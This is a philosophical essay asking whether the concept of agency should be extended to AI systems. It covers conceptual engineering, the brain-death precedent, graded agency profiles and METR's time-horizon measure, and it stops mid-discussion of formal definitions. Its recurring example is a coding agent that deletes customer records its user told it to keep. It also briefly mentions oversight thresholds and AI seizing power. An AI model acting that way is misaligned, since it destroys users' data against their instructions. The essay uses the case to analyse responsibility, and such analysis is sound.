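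## Should the concept of agency be extended to machines?

An honest revision of a concept can still be unwise. If engineers, lawyers and philosophers openly agreed to count coding agents as agents in the same sense as people, they would deceive nobody, but they might make it harder to decide who pays when software deletes a customer's records. Some philosophers of technology treat decisions about revising concepts as design problems, asking what has gone wrong with our existing words and what we need them for.

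### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may lead people to revise it. It uses Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr's typology. In a conceptual gap, we have no concept for something new. In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept seems to fit and we are unsure which to use. In a conceptual misalignment, people apply a concept without hesitation, but doing so conflicts with values they would endorse on reflection.

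AI plausibly causes all three. The overlap is between "agent" and "object". A coding agent is an object that a company can own, copy and delete, and it also pursues a goal all day. Overlap is harmless in itself, as with dogs, which are both agents and property, but it causes trouble when the two words bring conflicting rules. If a firm's machine damages something, we ask who built it and who was using it, whereas if an employee does the damage, we also ask what the employee was thinking. A coding agent that deletes records invites both responses.

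Hopster et al. find a possible gap in our moral vocabulary. A moral agent is someone we can hold responsible, and a moral patient is someone whose interests matter for their own sake. We model the first on reflective adults and the second on sentient animals, and neither model fits social robots well. We may need another concept, such as a moral status that depends on a robot's relationships with people. They add that this diagnosis is open to dispute, because some people may see an overlap where others see a gap.

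In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of new technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter described them as "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Several researchers who had earlier compared language models to parrots replied that the letter wrongly attributed agency to the systems, and that the people who built them were accountable. On this view, it could be wrong to call a system an agent even if the word describes its behaviour well, because the word helps builders avoid blame.

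That argument assumes that people infer accountability from agency, and they don't always. If a dog bites someone, we can say the dog did it and still sue the owner. But people may find software easier to blame than a dog because it can apologize fluently, and companies have more to gain from misplaced blame than dog owners do.

Hopster and Löhr think that when a new technology disrupts a concept, people mainly want to keep the concept useful. Philosophers often describe conceptual engineering, the project of deciding what our concepts should mean, as a way to improve them, but Hopster and Löhr think this misdescribes most responses to new technology. The word "agent" helped us decide whom to question, blame and restrain, and it worked well enough while only people and animals pursued complicated goals. Revising it now may clear up the confusion that the technology caused without leaving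 us better off than we were before the technology arrived. Hopster and Löhr's clearest precedent is the concept of death.

### The precedent of brain death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat, and their brains stopped working within minutes. Doctors rarely had to ask which of these counted as death because they happened at nearly the same time.

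By the 1960s, a mechanical ventilator could keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and the heart would keep beating as long as it had oxygen. Two French neurologists had described such patients as "beyond coma" in 1959. They were warm and had a pulse, but they would never wake up or breathe unaided. Switching off the ventilator might count as killing them if they were alive, but if they were dead, the hospital was ventilating a corpse. Surgeons also needed to know whether they could take organs from these patients, especially after the first human heart transplant in December 1967.

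In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. To meet it, a patient had to show no response to any stimulus, no movement or breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity could confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs in people who recover. The committee gave practical reasons for the change, citing the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy that old criteria could cause when surgeons wanted organs. It said little about why a patient in this condition was dead rather than dying.

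The Uniform Determination of Death Act followed in 1981, as a model for American states to adopt. Under the act, people are dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have, including those of the brain stem. The act leaves the choice of tests to accepted medical standards, so doctors could improve the tests without asking legislators to change the law. Everything that had depended on someone being dead, such as inheritance and burial, could still depend on it.

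The disputes continue. Some patients who meet the usual tests still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hormones, so it is doubtful that *all* functions of the brain have stopped. In 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead after complications from surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for religious objections. Her heart kept beating there until 2018, and she has a death certificate from each state. An attempt to update the act stalled in 2023 because the people revising it could not agree.

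Still, most hospitals can now answer a question they could not answer in 1965, which is roughly what Hopster and Löhr mean by preserving a concept's function. Critics can reply that the function was partly to supply organs, and that we should first ask whether a function is worth preserving.

The precedent of death is less encouraging for agency because decisions about death require a single shared answer. A surgeon must know whether a patient is dead before removing the heart, and the family, the hospital and the court must all use the same answer. No single decision depends in this way on whether a coding agent is an agent. A court could decide who pays for the deleted records and leave the other questions open. There is therefore less pressure to agree on one definition of agency, and less reason to want one.

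### Designing a concept on purpose

Rudolf Carnap set out the classic method for revising a concept in 1950. He called it explication, and it replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept has to meet four requirements:

- similarity: we can use it in most of the cases where we used the old one
- exactness: clear rules govern its use
- fruitfulness: it lets us state many general laws or, in mathematics, theorems
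- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them. The new concept was less similar to the old one than it could have been, but Carnap thought the change was well worth it because zoologists could make far more generalizations that were true of everything the new concept covered.

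Willison's tools-in-a-loop definition is simple and fairly exact. It is also fruitful for engineers, who can infer that such a system may retry a failed step and may run up a large bill if it keeps retrying. But it has little similarity to everyday usage, since it excludes people and animals. A definition based on beliefs and desires is much closer to everyday usage, but we can't yet apply it to machines with any exactness. We can use Carnap's requirements to identify what each definition sacrifices, but we need some other basis for choosing between them.

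To decide whether to extend the concept of agency to machines, we need to know what the concept is for. The philosopher Sally Haslanger started from this kind of question in a 2000 paper on gender and race, asking what we *want* them to be as well as what they are. Her purpose was to understand and fight injustice, so she proposed, roughly, that to be a woman is to be socially subordinated on the basis of features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Critics pointed out that women who aren't subordinated would then not count as women. Haslanger could accept this because she wasn't trying to match ordinary usage. Her example shows that a purpose can greatly change a definition, and that the result can look strange to someone who doesn't share the purpose.

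People use the word "agent" for several purposes. An engineer wants to know which programs need a stopping condition, a security team wants to know which ones can do damage, and a court wants to know whom to hold liable. Haslanger's approach would give each of them a definition, but those definitions might not match.

In an objection to Carnap published in 1963, P. F. Strawson argued that explication changes the subject. Someone who wishes they understood the human heart doesn't want a physiology textbook. Similarly, someone who wonders whether a machine could ever really *do* anything won't be satisfied to hear that it runs tools in a loop.

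Hopster et al. reply that changing the subject is sometimes what we need. They grant that astronomers changed the subject when they redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, but think the new subject was better for science to discuss. This argument is less persuasive for agency than for planets. Hardly anything depended on the old meaning of "planet", whereas people who ask whether software can act for reasons will still want to know after engineers have redefined "agency".

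Another possible answer is that a revised concept still has the same subject if people use it for the same purpose. "Dead" arguably had the same subject in 1982 as in 1950, since people used it to decide the same things. But this answer requires some agreement about the concept's purpose, and we have just seen three candidates for "agent". IVADO (2026) raised the same worry for the May 2026 symposium on agency, asking one panel how to compare philosophical and technical criteria without using the same concept to refer to different things.

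Strawson's objection is strongest when someone uses a new definition to answer an old question. An engineer would do this by defining "agent" in terms of loops and then concluding that machines act for reasons.

### Agents without minds

Scientists sometimes extend a concept because the extension is useful. Richard Dawkins did this with "phenotype", the observable traits that an organism's genes help to produce. His "extended phenotype" includes a beaver's dam as well as its teeth. *Conceptual engineering and conceptual extension in science* defends treating such extensions as practical choices about how to use a word, which scientists can make without first discovering what phenotypes really are.

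Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed extending moral agency to machines in 2004. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) contrasts their view with the standard one, on which a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be conscious. Floridi and Sanders argued for a "mind-less morality" that requires none of these mental states. According to *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, they hold that an artificial system may count as an agent if it displays interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

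A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without a direct external cause. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, which is roughly learning from experience. A thermostat is interactive but probably not autonomous, since it switches only in response to the temperature. A robot vacuum does well on all three because it starts itself and learns the room's layout.

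Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. One of their examples is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie drew a bead to choose a move, and after each game he added or removed beads so that successful moves became more likely. MENACE is adaptable at a level of abstraction that includes only its moves, because over many games it appears to learn. It is not adaptable when the observer sees the boxes and knows the rule for the beads, because it then appears to follow a fixed procedure.

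A coding agent can also look different at different levels of abstraction. Its user may correct it in the morning and find that it avoids the mistake in the afternoon, while an engineer may see a model whose weights never change and a record that keeps getting longer. Floridi and Sanders don't think either of them is mistaken, but they think anyone who calls something an agent should state the level of abstraction. Their view makes agency relative to a description, as do some mathematical definitions.

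Critics can object that anything can count as an agent if we look at it carelessly enough. The best reply is that we should look at people and machines at the same level of detail, and choose a level that suits our purpose. For example, a hospital trying to prevent harm can sensibly monitor what its staff and software do to patients, but this leaves out what a judge would need to know about intentions.

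Floridi and Sanders tried to allow for this by separating accountability from responsibility. In their sense, a program is accountable if it is the source of some good or harm. We can then modify, disconnect or delete it without blaming it. Deborah Johnson and other defenders of the standard view think this isn't *moral* agency, because a moral agent needs beliefs, desires and other states that together make up a reason to act. Part of the disagreement is about the word "moral". Both sides can agree that a hospital should disconnect a program that keeps harming patients, and that it makes no sense to resent the program.

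### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh (2024), in *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, goes further and drops all conditions on what an agent is like. Most theories define agency by capacities, which something can have without using them. Soltanzadeh defines agents as things that have an impact on the people who attribute agency. On this definition, an asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way isn't an agent, because it plays no part in anything we do. Neither is an alien hermit thinking about the meaning of life on a remote planet. But a die is an agent when somebody rolls it to decide what to wear. An ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images, but not for one who ignores the same images.

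These verdicts are odd, but Soltanzadeh offers the account to people who govern technology, not as a universal truth about agency. It addresses a weakness in their rules. Many policies require a human to supervise an automated system, on the assumption that the human's judgement will affect what happens. But people tend to over-rely on automated advice. They also get tired and lose the skills they hand over to machines. A supervisor may have every capacity that philosophers have required of an agent and still approve whatever the machine recommends. A regulator who looks for impact would notice that this supervisor has hardly any.

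Some earlier theories also focused on relationships, but attributed agency only to a whole combination of people and machines. Soltanzadeh gives the example of a military operator who watches a radar screen. Under these theories, neither the operator nor the radar is an agent, but the pair is. The pair belongs to a unit, and the unit to an army, so the same reasoning leads to one very large agent, with nobody in particular to hold liable. Soltanzadeh instead allows agents at every level. The radar is an agent because it affects what the operator believes, and the pair is an agent because it affects what the commander believes.

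Agency then comes in degrees that depend on how much impact something has, and Soltanzadeh lists six channels for this impact: setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing and regulating. In the case of the deleted customer records, the user set the goal, and the coding agent read the files, evaluated them and acted. An AI company designed the system, and regulators may have had rules about what such a system could touch. This list is a better guide to whom and what to investigate after an accident than asking whether the software has beliefs.

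Better AI can't make the account obsolete, because its definition of agency doesn't depend on what AI can do. But the status of a particular system can change as soon as people start or stop listening to it. This applies to humans too, and Soltanzadeh accepts that a technician's status as an agent depends on whether their company listens to their ideas. That would be an alarming basis for deciding who has rights, and Soltanzadeh says that theories based on capacities suit human rights better.

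It is also hard to see why having an impact on what people do should be called "agency". A rainstorm that keeps everyone indoors has such an impact, so it seems to qualify. Regulators could investigate impact just as well under the name "impact", which doesn't suggest that its cause wants anything.

### What a borrowed word brings with it

Eloïse Soulier opposes extending the concept of agency to machines in *Should we speak of machine agency? A case against conceptual extension*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2026. Her University of Hamburg page describes a wider interest in how our choice of concepts shapes the digital world, and whether we can do anything about it. If concepts do have such effects, a careful definition isn't enough to justify speaking of "machine agency". We also have to consider what people will do once they are used to hearing the term.

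*Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* (Fossa) gives one account of how this happens. Calling a self-driving car a tool, like a hammer, seems to leave something out, so we borrow words normally used for living things. These words bring expectations that only partly fit the machine. The new use also affects the old one. For example, people who often hear "autonomous" applied to machines that run unsupervised might come to think that a person's autonomy just means being left alone.

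Fossa thinks there is good reason to borrow the word "agency" for machines. Engineers design these systems to do unsupervised what only organisms used to do unsupervised, so the similarity is real and deliberate. This supports extending the word. It also explains why warnings against anthropomorphism have so little effect, since people are responding to a similarity that the designers created.

Some philosophers conclude that we should simply watch how usage develops. They ask on what basis we could call people wrong if enough of them came to call a robot a friend. But the number of people who call a robot a friend is little evidence of whether it would notice if they died. Fossa replies that people argue about such words and give reasons for their choices, which would make no sense unless some choices were better than others.

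Soulier's side could be right and still fail to change how people talk. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that no one can redesign a concept from outside, the way an engineer redesigns a bridge. People maintain concepts by constantly using them, contesting them and correcting one another, and a philosopher who proposes a revision is one more participant. For "agent", the other participants include companies with advertising budgets. It may already be more realistic to persuade people that some agents can't take the blame than to persuade them to stop saying "agent".

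### Could we use a different word?

A new term would avoid some of these problems. Doctors adopted "brain death", and Fossa notes that researchers on trust in technology have tried "e-trust", "robotrust" and "TRUST" in capital letters. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) propose "triadic agency", which combines the causal agency of an artefact with the intentional agency of the humans who design and use it. Their example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which software detected when a car was being tested and cut its pollution only then. "Triadic agency" lets us say that the software was essential to the fraud and that people at Volkswagen meant to cheat, without suggesting that the software was dishonest.

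The term works well here because somebody intended what the software did. It is less informative when a coding agent deletes records that its user told it to keep. The software still caused the deletion, and people built and used it, but nobody intended the result. We would know whom to question, but not whether any of them did wrong.

A new term also wouldn't settle how to read older rules. No 1990 contract mentions triadic agency, so a lawyer would still have to decide whether the software was one of the firm's "agents". The term "brain death" succeeded because legislators defined it as a form of death, so every existing rule about the dead applied to it. New terms also get shortened. Most careful writers who start with "artificial agent" or "AI agent" soon write just "agent".

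### Capability or function?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people can talk to in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects.

An analysis of how people used the word "assistant" in 2024 would have had to give a prominent place to Siri and Alexa, which mostly set timers and played music. The DeepMind definition is closer to conceptual engineering, because it picks out the systems whose ethical problems the researchers wanted to discuss, many of which did not exist yet. It is also functional. It identifies assistants by what they are for, whereas a capability-based definition would list what they must be able to do. (The function of an assistant is a different thing from the function of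 a concept, which is what Hopster and Löhr want to preserve.)

Functional definitions allow for failure. A broken thermostat is still a thermostat, and an assistant that books the wrong flight is still an assistant. Functional definitions also stay useful longer than definitions based on capability. If someone in 2024 had defined an advanced assistant as one that can finish an hour of a programmer's work without help, the standard would have been demanding then, but by late 2026 it would hardly distinguish one system from another. The DeepMind definition still picks out the systems that act for users.

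Defining AI assistants by their function also has weaknesses. The definition includes the phrase "artificial agent", so anyone who doubts that software can be an agent will doubt that there are any AI assistants. It would also need revising if assistants began to choose projects that no user had asked for. And a system's function is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A model sold for answering questions would be classified with harmless chatbots even if it could break into a bank's computer systems.

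The 1981 act on death is a possible model for managing this. Its criterion has stayed the same for over 40 years, despite its faults, partly because it left the tests to doctors. We could similarly define an AI agent by what it does, such as pursuing a goal by acting on things outside the conversation, and leave its capabilities to separate tests that researchers revise as needed. A coding agent would then count as an agent both in 2024 and now, and anyone deciding whether to give it access to customer records would look at this year's test results.

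## Can defining agency by degrees avoid revision?

Even if we define an AI agent by what it does and test its capabilities separately, we still have to decide which systems count as agents. Some researchers would rather ask how much agency a system has, and of what kinds. They propose an agency profile, which scores the system on each of several dimensions. When a more capable system appears, they can give it higher scores without changing the definition.

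Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argued for degrees because the usual definitions treat all AI systems alike. On Longin's reading, Davidson's theory excludes all of them, because none has beliefs and desires that arise from the system itself. A broader definition requires only that something be distinct from its environment and regulate its exchanges with that environment according to its own norms. This definition includes single cells and, Longin argued, every AI system. Longin therefore proposed a scale with the broad definition at one end, Davidson's at the other and further sets of criteria in between. But a single scale requires us to rank every pair of systems, so other proposals use several dimensions.

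### Which dimensions?

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency as a point in a space with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons.

A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it seeks certain states in many situations, returns to them after a disturbance, and is easier to predict once we attribute goals to it. Bacteria and chess programs meet this definition, but a pocket calculator doesn't because there is no state it keeps seeking. A highly goal-directed system represents the value of different outcomes and works out which action is likely to lead to the best one, instead of repeating whatever worked before. Psychologists can test animals for this difference by, for example, training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing, it is probably acting out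 of habit.

Dung defines minimal autonomy as the ability to start acting without someone else's prompt. High autonomy also requires the system to learn, so that its designer's choices don't determine most of what it does. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another person's help. Dung accepts the awkward consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency in this respect.

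A system begins to plan when it learns to value some outcomes because they lead to others, and it ranks higher on planning the further ahead it can plan. In Dung's sense, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition, so something could conceivably get the top score on all of them without experiencing anything.

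Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived four dimensions from what their seven definitions of an AI agent had in common, each with levels from 0 to 5. Their scales are simplified here.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | Observes but changes nothing | No goal | No tasks |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
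| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | A goal divided into sub-goals | Several different domains |
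| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people | Many sub-goals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy is the most complicated score because it combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A program that completely controls a simulated city gets the same score as a robot that slightly affects a real one. The two researchers present these scores as rough guides to risk, and say the weighting may need adjusting for particular uses.

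Chai and Railton list seven capacities:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to actions
- choosing and starting actions
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from outcomes that differ from expectations
- exercising the other six without outside control.

Chai and Railton do not divide agents' profiles of capacities into levels. A sponge larva's profile is low because it can't plan, though it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find somewhere on a reef to settle. More sophisticated agents also need capacities such as memory of particular events, communication and self-reflection. Chai and Railton think that types of agent may turn out to be clusters of nearby points in the space of possible profiles.

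### Scoring three systems

The table below applies Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels to three of the five test systems. They did not score these systems themselves, and some of the scores are debatable.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4: it cleans alone, but someone has to free it when it gets stuck | 3: it picks every move, but people start and end its games | 4: it finishes most projects alone, but a person takes over if it can't continue |
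| Efficacy | 3: it acts on a real floor, but only moves dust | 1: it can only change the position in a game | 3: it makes lasting changes to software, which affect the physical world mostly through people |
| Goal complexity | 2: it has one goal, but needs a route to reach it | 2: it has one goal, but needs many moves to reach it | 4: it divides a project into many sub-goals that depend on one another |
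| Generality | 1: it only cleans floors | 1: it only plays chess | 3: it works with code, ordinary language and data |

The chess program's scores match those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. They also scored two language models. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, got 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, from 2024, got 3, 3, 4 and 3. The coding agent in the table has the same scores as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus one point for autonomy because it can work for a day without asking for decisions. The systems changed a great deal, but they all fitted existing levels.

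Defining agency by degrees would also work for a system nobody has built yet. If a manufacturer gave the vacuum an arm so that it could tidy a room as well as clean the floor, its efficacy might rise to 4, its goal complexity to 3 and its generality to 2. We wouldn't need to argue about whether the arm had turned it into an agent.

But someone has to keep the scores up to date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same language model can have very different profiles in different products, and that adding memory or tools can change a profile even if the model stays the same. They recommend reassessing agents regularly and for each use. Profiles reduce the need to revise a definition partly by requiring people to revise descriptions of particular systems instead. This is usually an improvement, because people can check a score against what the system does.

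Scores also depend on who assigns them. Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room. Bent, using a different scheme, gave a standard robot vacuum its lowest score for learning, reasoning that it can't improve with experience. They may have had different machines in mind, or may disagree about whether making a map counts as learning.

### A minimum plus a spectrum

Bent tries to keep both a boundary between agents and other systems and degrees of agency. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans while adapting to circumstances, and keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Bent then rates systems that meet all three requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals,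 coherence over time, learning and autonomy.

The minimum excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify images, so "agent" doesn't apply to everything. The degrees distinguish a vacuum robot from a system that runs its own scientific research. Bent calls what the degrees measure "agenticness" rather than "agency" to avoid taking a position on the philosophical question.

However, the minimum for counting as an agent is still hard to apply. Bent says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment instead of being fixed targets for optimisation. A chess program seems to fail this requirement because its goal is always to win. A vacuum's goal is always a clean floor, yet Bent counts it as an agent because it adapts its route and recharges when necessary. A chess program also adapts its plan when its opponent does something unexpected. Bent's degrees are useful for describing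 both machines, but we would still have to revise or interpret the minimum to decide whether the chess program is an agent.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a single scale based on how much of a program's operation its AI model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing: the program just displays or uses its output |
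| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps come next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What the program can do at all, because the model writes and runs new code |

The program that sorts emails into complaints and refund requests is a router. The scale suits Mitchell and colleagues' argument that developers should not build systems at the top level because risks to people grow as users give up control. It is less useful as a general account of agency, since it has no place for a thermostat or a dog.

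### Measuring one thing in hours

The levels in these schemes are rough, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, time. It calculates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task that the model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

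METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and times the successful attempts. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to its successes and failures. We can write the curve as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. Suppose that *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The agent then has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour one.

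*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a working week and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

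Unlike "frontier", an hour of human work is a fixed unit, so we can place GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 on the same scale. But the tasks used to measure models on that scale have had to change. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

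Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different ways of handling the human data, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

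Most of the tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a computer can score them, that none involves dealing with other agents and that few carry a penalty for mistakes, all of which METR had acknowledged. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful.

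Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates what AI does in practice. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time in October on research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours rather than a week. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI estimated success on its own researchers' work, while METR mostly uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions. The gap between them shows how much a horizon depends on the kind of task.

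Even a perfect time horizon would measure capability, meaning what a system can achieve when given a task, and not agency. It wouldn't show whether the system would start anything by itself, persist when nobody asked it to, or act for reasons. It also wouldn't show how long the system works without supervision. METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one attempt where a person would iterate. If a future model could do a week's work in a single reply, it would have a long horizon without needing a loop. Conversely, a bacterium pursues goals all the time but couldn't do any of METR's tasks.

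The horizon could still be useful as part of a profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the length of the tasks a system can do, compared with the time people need, is a rough measure of goal complexity. It would be little help in measuring the other three dimensions.

### Can a profile go out of date?

Defining agency by degrees doesn't rule out revision, because the choice of dimensions can become outdated as capabilities change. The schemes of Dung, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Chai and Railton, and Bent all include autonomy and something about goals, but only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality, and only Dung includes acting for reasons. None has a dimension for how many copies of a system can work at once, which hardly mattered for robots but matters a lot for software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's types of environment already fit coding agents poorly. They distinguish simulations,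 environments where people must carry out what the system suggests, and physical environments. A customer database doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because it isn't a simulation and a coding agent can delete it without a person's help or any physical action.

Bent replies that researchers can add dimensions as they learn more. This is still revision, but it is less disruptive than changing a yes-or-no definition because the old scores remain correct. The effect on rankings is also limited. Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the robot vacuum in the table has more agency than the chess program. If we add a dimension for how far ahead a system plans, the chess program scores higher on it, so neither has more agency overall. Under this rule, a new dimension can remove a ranking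 but can never reverse it, because the vacuum would still score higher on autonomy and efficacy.

Agents with very different abilities can also end up together at a scale's top level. Ordinary coding agents now write and run new code, which puts them at Mitchell and colleagues' highest level, unless we exclude those whose developers restrict what the code can do. The scale can't distinguish an agent that writes a ten-line script from one that builds an application in a day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid part of this problem by defining their top levels in absolute terms, since nothing can be more general than a system that does every human cognitive task. But two systems at level 5 could still differ enormously in how well they do those tasks, because the scheme doesn't score skill. A scale in hours has no top level, although METR has to keep finding harder tasks to continue using it.

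Some people will find profiles unsatisfying because we often can't use them to say which system has more agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. It scores higher than the coding agent on efficacy and lower on generality, so neither ranks higher under Dung's rule. This will happen more often as researchers add dimensions. If scores were independent and never tied, one system would rank above the other in one of every eight pairs with four dimensions, and one of every 64 with seven. Real scores aren't independent, since a system that plans well often does other things well, but many pairs would still have no ranking.

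We could add up the scores, but then we would have to decide how to weigh autonomy against generality, and the old disagreement about what matters most in agency would return. Dung thinks we should avoid an overall ranking. Someone worried about an AI system seizing power should look at its planning, autonomy and efficacy, while someone asking whether its interests matter might care more about whether it can reflect on and endorse them. Neither needs to know which system has the most agency. Philosophers who deny that agency is a quantity will object to the scores themselves, though they could accept them as descriptions of something else.

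However, even if agency has many degrees, a decision often has only two outcomes. A company must either let a program change its customers' records or not, and the same difficulty arises with laws and moral rules. Dung offers a cut-off: anything without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. This settles whether something is an agent, but it counts bacteria, chess programs and people all as agents, so it won't help the company decide.

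Profiles are more useful if we choose a different cut-off for each purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic reviews may be enough for a system at level 1 for autonomy, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. The company could similarly require approval for any system with an efficacy of 3 or more. That rule would cover the coding agent, but also the robot vacuum that cleans the office. Adding a second condition, such as a goal complexity of at least 4, would exempt the vacuum. The company would then have to decide how many sub-goals count as "many", the threshold between levels 3 and 4.

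## Can a mathematical definition stay fixed?

A formula gives the same answer to everyone who puts in the same numbers, whereas words like "many" leave room for argument about every new system. AI researchers have proposed several formulas for agency or goal-directedness since 2018. Most develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that whether something is an agent depends on how well we can predict it by treating it as one.

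### Predicting things by their goals

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can take the physical stance and use its make-up and the laws of physics. We can take the design stance and assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. If this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, Dennett saw no further question about whether it *really* has beliefs and goals.

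Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is about as simple as "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" and predicts the same thing. AlphaGo contains a network that plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot about its moves.

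### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that converts inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal it pursues more or less rationally. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between the two descriptions. We multiply each description's prior weight, which is how likely we thought it was beforehand, by the probability it assigned to what the system did.

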